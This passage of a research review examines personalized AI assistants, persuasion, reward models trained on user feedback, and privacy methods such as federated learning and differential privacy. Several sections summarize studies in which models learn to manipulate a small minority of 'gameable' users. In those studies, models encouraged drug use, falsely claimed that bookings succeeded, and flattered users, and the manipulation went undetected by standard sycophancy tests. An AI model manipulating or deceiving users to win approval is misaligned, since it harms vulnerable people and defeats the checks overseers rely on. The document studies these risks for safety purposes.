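| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the AI | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted from the AI | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The suggestions came from a task at the end of the study. Participants listed other uses for a household item, and they believed that their bonus depended partly on the uses being plausible. Only the memory group's 0.17 was statistically significant, and that analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of outcomes tested. Although the effects were small, participants did notice the personalization. Both groups rated their chatbot as much more personalized than the control group did, by 0.67 and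 0.79 standard deviations.

Time made more difference. Closeness rose by 0.19 standard deviations with each session, or about three quarters of a standard deviation from the first day to the last. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and reported deeper conversations. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure, since they occurred with and without personalization. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions every day. About 10 percent of those who finished the first session later dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

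The amount of personal information participants disclosed didn't quite match their own reports. Participants in the memory group revealed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per session, compared with 3.04 in the control group. The overall difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), but the number grew faster in the memory group. If the effect is real, users reveal more to an assistant that remembers what they say, whether or not they feel that they are confiding in it.

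After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The memory chatbot's prompt already contained instructions on how to personalize, and these may have made its advice less welcome. It didn't yet have any memories, so the amount it knew about people could hardly have put them off. The gap between the survey group and the control group shrank over the following days.

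This chatbot was not promoting a position or a product, and its instructions told it not to speculate about the user beyond the information provided. The study provides good evidence that a few days of ordinary personalization do not make people feel much closer to a chatbot or become much more credulous. It does not test how well a system could use the same information to change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues note that personalized reward models might have quite different effects.

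### Learning to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to steer people's choices in simple laboratory games. They first used records of people playing the games to fit a small neural network that predicted each player's next choice from the player's earlier choices and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train the program, called the adversary, against players simulated by this network. The adversary faced real people only after this training.

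In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, and its goal was to make players prefer a target square. The 157 new players chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

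In another game, players had to press a key when a common shape appeared but not when a rare one did. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the third game, which tested trust, players could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned a generous share in the early rounds and then sharply less. Another, trained to make the outcome fair, left the two sides with more equal earnings than random repayments did.

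These adversaries relied mainly on a model of how people in general learn, fitted to other players' choices. In the games with squares and investments, the adversary also tracked the current player's choices and adjusted to them. In the game with shapes, the adversary had no information about the player and still caused extra errors. Dezfouli and colleagues did not run the same game with and without this tracking, so their results do not show how much it added.

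The general model clearly mattered. Against simulated people, the adversary trained on human data steered 76 percent of choices to the target square, compared with 58 percent for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm. But these were short games played for small sums, and the adversary controlled the rewards, which gave it more power over what happened to players than an assistant has over its user when it can only offer advice.

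### Months of one person's reactions

None of these experiments tested a profile learned from months of one person's reactions and then used on that person over a long period. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from other people's changes of belief, and its only information about a new participant's background came from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot stored what people had told it over five days, but not which advice had worked. The adversary in the laboratory games did learn from an individual's reactions, but only for one session. Park and colleagues used years of Reddit posts to predict what would change someone's mind, but did not try to change it.

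A profile could become much more accurate over time, since a usable estimate of A's susceptibility to praise took about a hundred recommendations in each wording. An experiment with a single conversation can't collect that many reactions, but an assistant used daily might. Rahman and colleagues note that ChatGPT began offering "financial memories" and connections to users' financial accounts in June 2026. A system with that access could in principle observe what people do after it advises them.

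The effects of separate conversations might also add up. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the UK experiment still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change in opinion. But the activity-monitor reminders lost their effect as people received more of them, and a tactic that works in one subject may fail in another. The existing evidence doesn't show which of these tendencies would be stronger over several months.

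### Large effects on a few people

The average effect of personalization can be small even when its effect on a few people is large. Suppose that 98 percent of a seller's customers respond like A and 2 percent like B. Without profiles, the seller does best by praising everyone. With profiles, the seller can switch to "most people take this one" for the customers like B. Their acceptance rate rises by 13 percentage points, from 42 to 55 percent, but the average across all customers rises by only 0.26 points.

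In the UK experiment, personalization may have moved everyone by the average of 0.43 points, or it may have moved 2 percent of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest. These possibilities would be hard to distinguish even in an experiment of that size. If final opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, a large effect on only 2 percent of people would raise the variance by about 1.5 percent. With 30,000 people in each group, the sampling error in comparing the groups' variances would be a little over 1 percent.

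The average limits how many people personalization could have strongly affected. If personalization never makes an argument less persuasive, no more than about 3 percent of people could have moved an extra 20 points or more, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. This limit doesn't hold if personalization makes arguments less persuasive to some people, because those losses would offset larger gains among others. The results for falsely personalized appeals suggest that this can happen when the system is wrong about the person.

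Nobody has shown that such a minority exists. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much people differ in their responses to the same message. Cheng and colleagues found no trait that changed the effect of flattery. Rahman and colleagues found signs that people with less investment expertise were easier for the AI to influence, but only in an exploratory analysis.

Personal information can also help a persuader choose whom to approach. These experiments did not measure that benefit, because everyone in the treatment groups was a target. The most persuasive systems in the UK experiment moved participants by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. A single fact about a person can therefore identify where the same argument will have more effect, though this doesn't prove that opponents are more gullible, since people who already agree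 have less room to move. A fraudster who uses an identical script for every target may still profit from knowing such a fact. In simulations, models trained on user feedback have learned to single out a small minority of users for manipulation.

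## What happens when a model is trained to please each user

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the system a goal, such as a political position to argue for. When developers train a system on user feedback, they set no such goal and reward whatever users approve of. If some users approve of responses that mislead them, a system that can recognize those users will earn the most approval by misleading them and treating everyone else well.

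### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps until the users' ratings stopped rising:

1. The model talks to a fresh batch of users, whose situations and opening messages come from another language model.
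2. A language model playing the user rates each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. A training algorithm makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

They did this in four settings. At first, every user was gameable, which means that harmful behavior could win their positive feedback.

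| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs, and wants approval | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
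| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The original model had behaved well except for some of the action advice and a tendency to agree about politics. It learned the harmful behavior from its own replies, without anyone writing harmful ones for it to imitate. Some of its replies happened to be a little more encouraging than others and got slightly better ratings, so the next round started from a model that was more likely to produce them.

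### When only a few users are gameable

Most people with a drug problem would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of simulated users in the therapy setting, and only the "gameable" ones gave approving ratings to encouragement to do harm. Each user came with background notes like those an assistant's memory might contain. The notes on gameable users mentioned traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily, while the notes on the others suggested independence. The model saw the notes and the user's message, but no label showing which group the user belonged to.

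Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. According to the researchers' forum post of the same title, gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice regardless of their share of the population.

One test used two descriptions of the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was thinking of taking a small dose to get through his shifts. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress. This model had been trained with 10 percent gameable users, and the researchers asked it to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. In the first case it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming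 back to therapy." More often, its reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of planning.

A model can learn which users to exploit without being told that they are gullible. In further experiments, with half the users gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the notes about gullibility with other cues. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.

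Another version had no notes, and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. So the model often identified gameable users, but it also mistakenly harmed many people who would not have rewarded the behavior.

The rarer the gameable users are, the stronger a cue has to be. Suppose an assistant must choose between the two original answers for someone who may be like A or like B. The affirming answer 2 earns 0.83 more reward than answer 1 from someone like B and 0.36 less from someone like A. Answer 2 therefore has the higher expected reward once the probability that the user is like B exceeds 30 percent. If 2 percent of users are like B, a cue has to be about 21 times as common among them as among the rest to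 push the probability that high. Favorite colors were a strong enough cue because the researchers had made them match the two groups. Real cues may be much weaker, in which case reward maximization would not target most members of a small minority.

These experiments used no personalized reward model or user vectors, and nobody measured anyone's susceptibility. A single model served everybody, and it had learned in its weights how to exploit a certain kind of user. Stealing or deleting one user's record would not have changed what it had learned, and it could exploit a new user of that kind from the first conversation. Exploitation therefore doesn't require a personal record, so the link between preference records and exploitation is looser than the original worry suggests. But when a rare type of user doesn't give a strong cue, a record can supply one.

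### Why standard tests can miss it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of users in therapy talk were gameable, the scores showed no difference from before training.

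The likely reason is that the test questions contain no sign of a gameable user. Replying to a comment on the forum post, the researchers guessed that their models would look much more sycophantic if the test prompts included the character traits. They thought such tests would be cheap to run regularly on all users' stored memories but would miss some of the harmful behavior.

Tests given before training are not much better at identifying the models at risk. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in adapted versions of three of the four settings, with half the users gameable. They then checked whether each model's earlier scores on safety benchmarks predicted how much more harmfully it treated the gameable users. Most benchmarks did not. A sycophancy benchmark predicted this very well for action advice, where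 models that started out less sycophantic exploited users less (a correlation of −0.87), but not reliably in the other two settings.

### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their setup are unrealistic. A booking tool doesn't fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't usually have a good experience that improves their ratings of the chatbot. They say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in a model, not how often it does. If a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind, a model could learn to identify them during training. They also suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, since a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training data is about the city. A large service would have many such conversations even if they were rare. Running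 the experiment on real people would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify ethically in a setting like therapy talk.

This is a good answer to the objection that gameable users are rare, but it doesn't show that real ones are easy to recognize. Eshuijs and colleagues scored the original messages for action advice and political questions and found too little difference between more and less gameable users, so they had a language model rewrite some of the messages to increase it.

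Simulated users also behave differently from people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in their experiment. On a ten-point scale, the simulated users scored 3.41 for sycophancy toward the assistant, while the real users scored 1.18. In the real conversations, when either the user or the assistant was more sycophantic, the other tended to be more sycophantic in the next turn. In the simulated conversations, the assistant became less sycophantic after the user became more sycophantic. Simulations could therefore understate some risks and overstate others.

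The follow-up by Eshuijs and colleagues shows that the result was not limited to one model or training method. Their method compares five replies to the same message, so it mostly reinforces things a model already says fairly often. Some models still learned to exploit gameable users. Larger models exploited users less in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in action advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72). The researchers traced this difference to features such as the therapist role and whether the model had to infer what the user wanted. In therapy talk, safe replies could also earn high ratings, and the larger models tended to find them. Training on approval therefore does not always lead to exploitation, even when exploitation would be rewarded.

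The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's assistant would receive a heart emoji, as about one in a thousand did. They then trained chat models on a mixture of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the heart reward increased the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight by 28 percent. The models became more positive and bubbly. Their helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

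Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and with too much optimization the model began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get them. The heart reward also penalized some proper refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. The model was trained on feedback pooled across users, and the researchers did not report whether it treated some users worse than others. The study therefore shows that a company can train a model on real approval and get one that tries to win it, but not that such a model learns to single people out.

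### Individual tuning with 530 people

PRISM-X, the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, is the best available test of what training on individual preferences adds when real people judge the result. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted versions used the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

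- the original model, with no further tuning
- a model tuned on everyone's earlier ratings together
- a model tuned on the same ratings with a personal set of soft tokens for each participant
- an untuned model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Participants did this four times, on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional well-being. They picked the best opening reply, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes and rated them from 0 to 100. They also stated what they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they did not actually pay.

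| Model | Best opening reply | Rating, compared with original | Weekly price, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Described in prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the original, but individual tuning beat pooled tuning by only 1.46 points out of 100. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the difference between the two tuned models in first-place rankings could easily have been due to chance. Some of tuning's advantage came from longer replies. With length held constant, the individually tuned model's lead over the original fell to 3.26 points and the pooled model's to 2.54, a gap of about 0.7 points.

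Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model may already adapt somewhat to individuals, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. Much of the poor result for prompting came from shorter replies, and the result may not apply to larger models with better prompts.

Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, more specific and more relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool. A language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the tuned models scored higher than the untuned ones by 0.50 on sycophancy, 0.46 on specificity and 0.63 on relationship-seeking. People gave higher ratings for all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points, and an extra point of specificity with 4.88. The rise in sycophancy would therefore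 account for about 1.1 rating points and the rise in specificity for about 2.2. This suggests that the tuned models were more popular largely because of good qualities such as specificity, but partly because they were more sycophantic.

### The individual part and the shared part

Those increases compare both tuned models with both untuned ones, so they don't show how much individual tuning contributed. That contribution can be roughly estimated from the regression Kirk and colleagues report, which implies that the two tuned models together averaged about 3.03 for sycophancy and 3.54 for relationship-seeking. The individually tuned model averaged 3.09 and 3.60, which would put the pooled model at about 2.97 and 3.47. By this estimate, pooled tuning added about 0.4 points for sycophancy and 0.6 for relationship-seeking over the untuned models, and individual tuning added roughly another tenth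 of a point to each.

On average, most of the measured risk came from the shared part. People's tastes overlap enough that a model can become more flattering by learning what everybody likes, without learning anything about B.

As with the persuasion results, this small average could hide a large effect on a few people. The average would also rise by a tenth of a point if the model flattered only eleven of the 530 participants more, by five points each. The published analysis doesn't examine this, but the scores for each participant could help test it. Even a strong result would need careful interpretation, because the ratings might reflect what those people talked about rather than how the model treated them.

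In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned a shared tactic and used individual cues to decide when to apply it. This suggests that the distinction between shared and individual is too simple. An audit of only the shared model's average behavior, or only one person's record, could miss this combination.

### More agreement without any further training

Deployed assistants rely mostly on stored text, so it matters whether that text changes their behavior without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it did for invented personas. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with material from real people. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each.

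The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts like those Cheng and colleagues had used, in which Reddit readers had sided against the poster. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

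| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Memory profiles had a large effect on three models and no clear effect on the other two. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either kind of context, so giving a model information about its user does not inevitably cause the problem. The Llama figures are less certain because 38 percent of the conversation histories made that model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude them.

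The increases in agreement don't seem to come from understanding the person. Students rated how accurately two of the models had inferred their personality, and higher ratings did not go with more agreement. Conversations that contained nothing about the student still raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 9 for Gemini. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain why they had more effect than the conversations they summarized. A model told to adapt to someone may agree more regardless of who that person is.

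In a second task, two of the models explained policies on ten political issues. Having a student's conversations made no overall difference to how closely the explanations matched the student's views. But when the model had inferred those views accurately, the match was closer by about a quarter to a half of a point on a four-point scale. So a model apparently has to know something about a person's politics to slant an explanation their way, although it can flatter them without knowing them.

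*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects with commercial and open-source memory systems, though it used conversations from an existing dataset and questions written to invite agreement. When users' questions contained factual errors, GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, on a scale where 100 means full resistance to sycophancy. The models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The systems also retrieved memories for unrelated questions.

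### Optimizing a reward learned from few comparisons

A personalized reward model can also cause harm by being wrong about the user. Overoptimization means pushing a learned score so high that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues studied this in pooled reward models and found that the gap between the learned reward and the true one grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that overoptimization can still happen when a reward model is highly accurate on held-out comparisons, because training then moves the language model toward answers unlike those in the comparisons.

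*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of training gets further from the ideal as the error in the reward grows and as the developer relaxes the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A reward fitted to one person should have larger errors than one fitted to thousands, because it is based on fewer comparisons.

Best-of-16 sampling shows the effect. Suppose the true rewards of a user's candidate answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 after 200 comparisons. If the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, their standard deviation is about 2 after only 12.

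| Comparisons from the user | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Both columns are relative to an average answer. With 12 comparisons, the score doubles while the real benefit halves, because the system mostly selects answers whose errors happen to be in their favor. (The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed errors.)

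The user still gains something in this example, but a systematic error makes things worse. Suppose B likes encouragement up to a point and finds gushing unbearable, but none of B's 12 comparisons included a gushing answer. With the fitted weight of 1.4, every further unit of affirmation still raises the score. An answer with almost no depth (0.1) and an affirmation of 2.0, far outside anything B has seen, would score 2.83, more than twice the 1.24 of the answer B actually likes. Comparisons from thousands of users would be more likely to include some gushing answers and show that people reject them.

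Cai and colleagues warn that limited and narrow feedback can make reward hacking worse in personalized systems. Williams and colleagues expect the exploitation they found to get worse if each user has a separately adapted model. Both claims are arguments, not results. Nobody appears to have measured how overoptimization changes with the number of comparisons from a single user.

The effect may be smaller for several reasons. Many designs learn only a few numbers about each person and take everything else from other users, which limits how much a few odd choices can distort the reward. They can also keep a new user's weights close to the average until there is enough evidence to move them. Eldagla and colleagues could delete the personal part of their model with almost no loss of accuracy, so optimizing for such a part might not change the answers much.

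If it goes wrong for one person, though, the error will be harder to notice. Meta's researchers could spot the affectionate farewells because the same phrase kept turning up in their model's replies. A quirk that training fitted to B alone would appear only in B's conversations, and B might be giving those replies a thumbs up.

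## Proposed limits on collecting and storing user models

An assistant can adapt to B's quirks only if some system has recorded them, so many proposed safeguards limit what that system collects and who can access the record. These limits work best against people who should not have the record, such as a thief or a data broker, and do much less about an assistant that holds it legitimately and is trained to please B.

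### Collecting less

Data minimization means collecting only the data a task needs. Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of a travel assistant, which may need to know a user's destination and preferences but not unrelated medical information. This is the most complete of the proposed protections, because nobody can steal or decode a fact that was never recorded. Its weakness is that almost any fact about a person would improve some answer, and so could count as needed. An assistant that recommends restaurants, for example, could open a user's medical records to check for allergies. Minimization also wouldn't remove B's weight on affirmation, because a personalized assistant needs that weight.

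Some data are not needed. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues described some participants to the model by demographics alone, and others by demographics plus a summary of their preferences and past conversations. Average ratings were 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the fuller description, but the untuned model also scored about 59 with no description. The demographic details seem to have made the answers worse, perhaps partly because prompted models wrote shorter replies.

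A developer can also ask people what they want instead of inferring it. After the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated six ways of personalizing an assistant on usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy. Methods based on explicit choices averaged 74.2 out of 100, and methods based on inference averaged 52.5. Stated preferences and ratings of answers were the most acceptable sources of data, while physiological responses and psychological characteristics were the least. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but felt it took away some of their control. These participants had twice signed up to rate chatbot answers for pay, so they may be more comfortable with ratings than most people.

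A system need not constantly ask users about their preferences. When participants saw the description of their ideal assistant they had written two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Almost half edited it, but the edits were mostly small.

A stated preference probably reflects what a user endorses better than a quick choice between two answers does, and it lets the user leave things out. But ratings also count as explicit choices, and choices like these produced B's weight of 1.4. The survey measured what data people are willing to share, not what is safe to optimize. The individually tuned model in PRISM-X learned from the kind of data people found most acceptable, yet was more sycophantic than the untuned models.

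### Keeping the user model on the device

In federated learning, each person's device trains a model on local data and sends only the model changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model. *A Survey of Personalized Federated Foundation Models for Privacy-Preserving Recommendation* (Li, Long et al., 2025) describes recommender systems in which the server coordinates the shared parameters and the user-specific parameters stay on the device. In this report's example, the provider would hold the functions for depth and affirmation, and B's phone would hold the numbers 0.3 and 1.4. Someone who broke into the provider's servers would find no user vectors.

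A federated design can still send user vectors to the server. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts variational preference learning to data that stay on users' devices. Each device runs its owner's comparisons through an encoder and gets a user vector of 32 numbers. It then sends the server the average vector, its variance and the number of comparisons, along with the device's changes to the shared model. The server sorts the vectors into clusters and passes them on to other users' devices, which use them to make up for having little data of their own. Later, the server uses the vectors again to train the language model.

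The method keeps the raw comparisons private but discloses the user model to the server. The vectors and variances take up only 256 bytes per user in each round, which the researchers count as an advantage, but B's whole profile fits in far less. They tested the method on artificial users, half of whom had only comparisons about helpfulness and half only comparisons about harmlessness. With 100 users and a two-billion-parameter model, its answers beat the original model's on helpfulness 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a federated method without personalization. The two groups' vectors also separated cleanly, which makes the personalization work but lets the server see which group a user belongs to.

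Even a vector that never leaves the phone can show up in the changes that do. Suppose each shared function is a weighted sum of text features, φ_k = θ_k · h, where h lists the features of an answer and θ_k lists the weights that all the devices train together. When B's phone takes one training step on a comparison, it changes θ_k in proportion to

w_Bk (1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) (h⁺ − h⁻)

Only the first factor, B's own weight, differs between the two functions, so the phone's change to the affirmation function is 1.4 / 0.3, or about 4.7, times its change to the depth function. A server can compute the ratio of B's weights by dividing one change by the other, no matter how many comparisons went into the step.

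The changes can also reveal the text itself. *SOMP* (2026) cites an earlier attack, DAGER, that exactly reconstructed entire batches of private text from gradients, the raw form of these changes. *SOMP*'s own method improves on such attacks for long texts and large batches. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the risk may be greater than the failure of existing attacks suggests. A reconstructed prompt could reveal far more about B than two weights would. Cryptographic protocols can let a server learn only the sum of many users' changes, which would hide the ratio in the example above.

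Li and colleagues instead propose a system that identifies the directions that carry sensitive traits and removes them before combining the changes. Someone must first decide which directions are sensitive, and in this scheme the devices upload additional statistics to help the server find them.

If the language model runs on the provider's servers and the phone sends B's vector with each request, the provider sees the vector every time. The phone could instead download several candidate answers and use the vector to pick one. But the provider would have to generate all the discarded answers, and B's next message would often reveal which one B had read. Running the whole language model on the phone avoids these problems but requires a smaller model.

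These limits don't change what the system optimizes. If it always picks the answer with the highest reward, B will get the shallow, affirming answer whether the system runs on a phone or in a data center.

### Differential privacy and its unit of protection

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one contributor. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one contributor's data, and for any set of outcomes O,

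P(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε P(M(S′) ∈ O) + δ

Swapping B's data for someone else's can therefore make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor is 1.6 for ε = 0.5, about 20 for ε = 3 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8. Developers usually meet the condition by capping each contributor's effect on a training step and adding enough random noise to hide it.

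The strength of a contributor's privacy protection depends heavily on whether it is defined for a single record or for everything they contribute. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) defines it for a single record, which consists of a prompt, two answers and the choice between them. The prompt is included because people reveal so much in it. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old engineer asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Under this definition, someone who contributes 50 records gets weaker protection for the 50 together than for each one.

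*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of a user's choices together, which is called user-level privacy, but treats the prompts and answers as public. This suits paid annotators who judge prepared questions better than it suits people who ask an assistant about their own lives.

User-level privacy is expensive. The simplest method flips some of each user's choices at random before training. If a user makes 50 comparisons and ε is 3, each recorded choice can match the real one only 51.5 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The method that Zhang and colleagues developed, AUP-RLHF, works on averages instead:

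1. It samples a group of users and averages each user's gradients, so that one person counts once however many comparisons they made.
2. It checks that most of these averages lie close together, and stops if they do not.
3. It removes users whose averages are far from most of the others.
4. It averages the rest and adds noise. Because the remaining users resemble each other, it needs less noise to hide any one of them.

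They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each. GPT-4 judged the trained model's summaries against those of the same model before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so the developer would have served users better by ignoring their preferences. At ε = 8, the setting with the factor of almost 3,000, AUP-RLHF won 63 percent of the time with a two-billion-parameter model, up from 39 percent at ε = 3.

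The third step could be a particular problem for personalization. If people like B are a small minority with distinctive choices, the method may keep removing them, and the shared functions may never learn to represent affirmation.

Cho and Sun reduce the loss of accuracy by adding noise only while training the reward model. Anything a developer then does with that reward model, such as best-of-N sampling, reveals nothing more about the training data and needs no further noise. With 32,000 training comparisons, their reward model ranked 58.9 percent of new pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7 percent at ε = 2. Two methods that added noise while training the language model itself scored 52 to 53 percent, though on a different measure. The comparison did not include a reward model trained without noise, so it does not show how much accuracy was lost to privacy. A higher ε means less noise, and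 quadrupling it added less than a percentage point, so the noise was probably not the main limit on accuracy. Cho and Sun attribute the limit to their simple design, which trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model.

They also proved that the error due to privacy shrinks with the square of the number of records, while the ordinary statistical error shrinks only in proportion to the number. Privacy protection can therefore add little error to a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, but much more to a model of one person fitted to twelve.

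### Why noise cannot hide a person's own vector

*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) studies models with the same structure as the running example, in which everyone shares a few functions and each person has a short vector of weights. The models predict numbers instead of comparisons. In each round of the algorithm, each user fits a vector to their own data with the shared functions held fixed, and the server then improves the shared functions using a noisy average of the users' gradients. At the end, the server publishes the shared functions, and each user fits a final vector that they never show to anyone.

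Researchers call this the billboard model because everyone can read the private result, as if it were posted on a billboard. The guarantee covers only that result, so the vectors stay private only because their owners don't share them. The guarantee also assumes a trustworthy server, since in this algorithm the server receives each user's gradient before adding the noise, and those gradients reveal the ratio of the user's weights in the same way as B's phone did.

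Adding noise to the vectors as well would defeat their purpose. Suppose the privacy guarantee also covered the answers each person receives, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. If someone with A's comparisons gets answer 2, the affirming one, in 10 percent of cases, then someone with B's comparisons can get it in at most 27 percent. For B to get it in 90 percent, ε would have to be at least 2.2. Strong differential privacy thus forbids the noticeable differences in treatment that good personalization requires, so anyone who sees a useful vector for B will learn something about B.

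Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns. If enough people who write in a certain way reward flattery, a model trained with differential privacy can still learn this and apply it to a new user who contributed no data. The tactics that models learned in the simulations by Williams and colleagues were patterns of this kind.

Privacy guarantees about training hardly apply to most current products, which store text and insert it when the user asks something. Salha-Galvan and Xu note that such guarantees do not cover profiles, memories or documents that the system adds later. They treat "the model is differentially private" and "the system protects the user's privacy" as separate claims, and a company could truthfully make the first while keeping a readable file on every customer.

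### Viewing, correcting and deleting

According to Monteiro and colleagues, the memory pages of current assistants let users read and delete stored memories. These are mostly facts that the user stated, sometimes paraphrased. Inferences are harder for users to control, because an assistant can make them without storing them. If it works out from B's messages that B is lonely, and does this again each time it is relevant, B has no entry to delete.

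The system that Monteiro and colleagues built for their study suggests what better controls might look like. It linked each inference to the messages it came from, so participants could see why the system had made it. The 18 participants were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some inferences were wrong or distorted, and participants tended to want these corrected or removed. Others were accurate but unwelcome, and some participants accepted these if they could restrict who used them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using inferences than with the company that runs the assistant using them. This difference matters because OpenAI has introduced ads based on the context of conversations.

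Users understandably trust the provider more than advertisers, but the provider is also the party that can train an assistant on their approval. A setting that blocks advertisers does not prevent that training.

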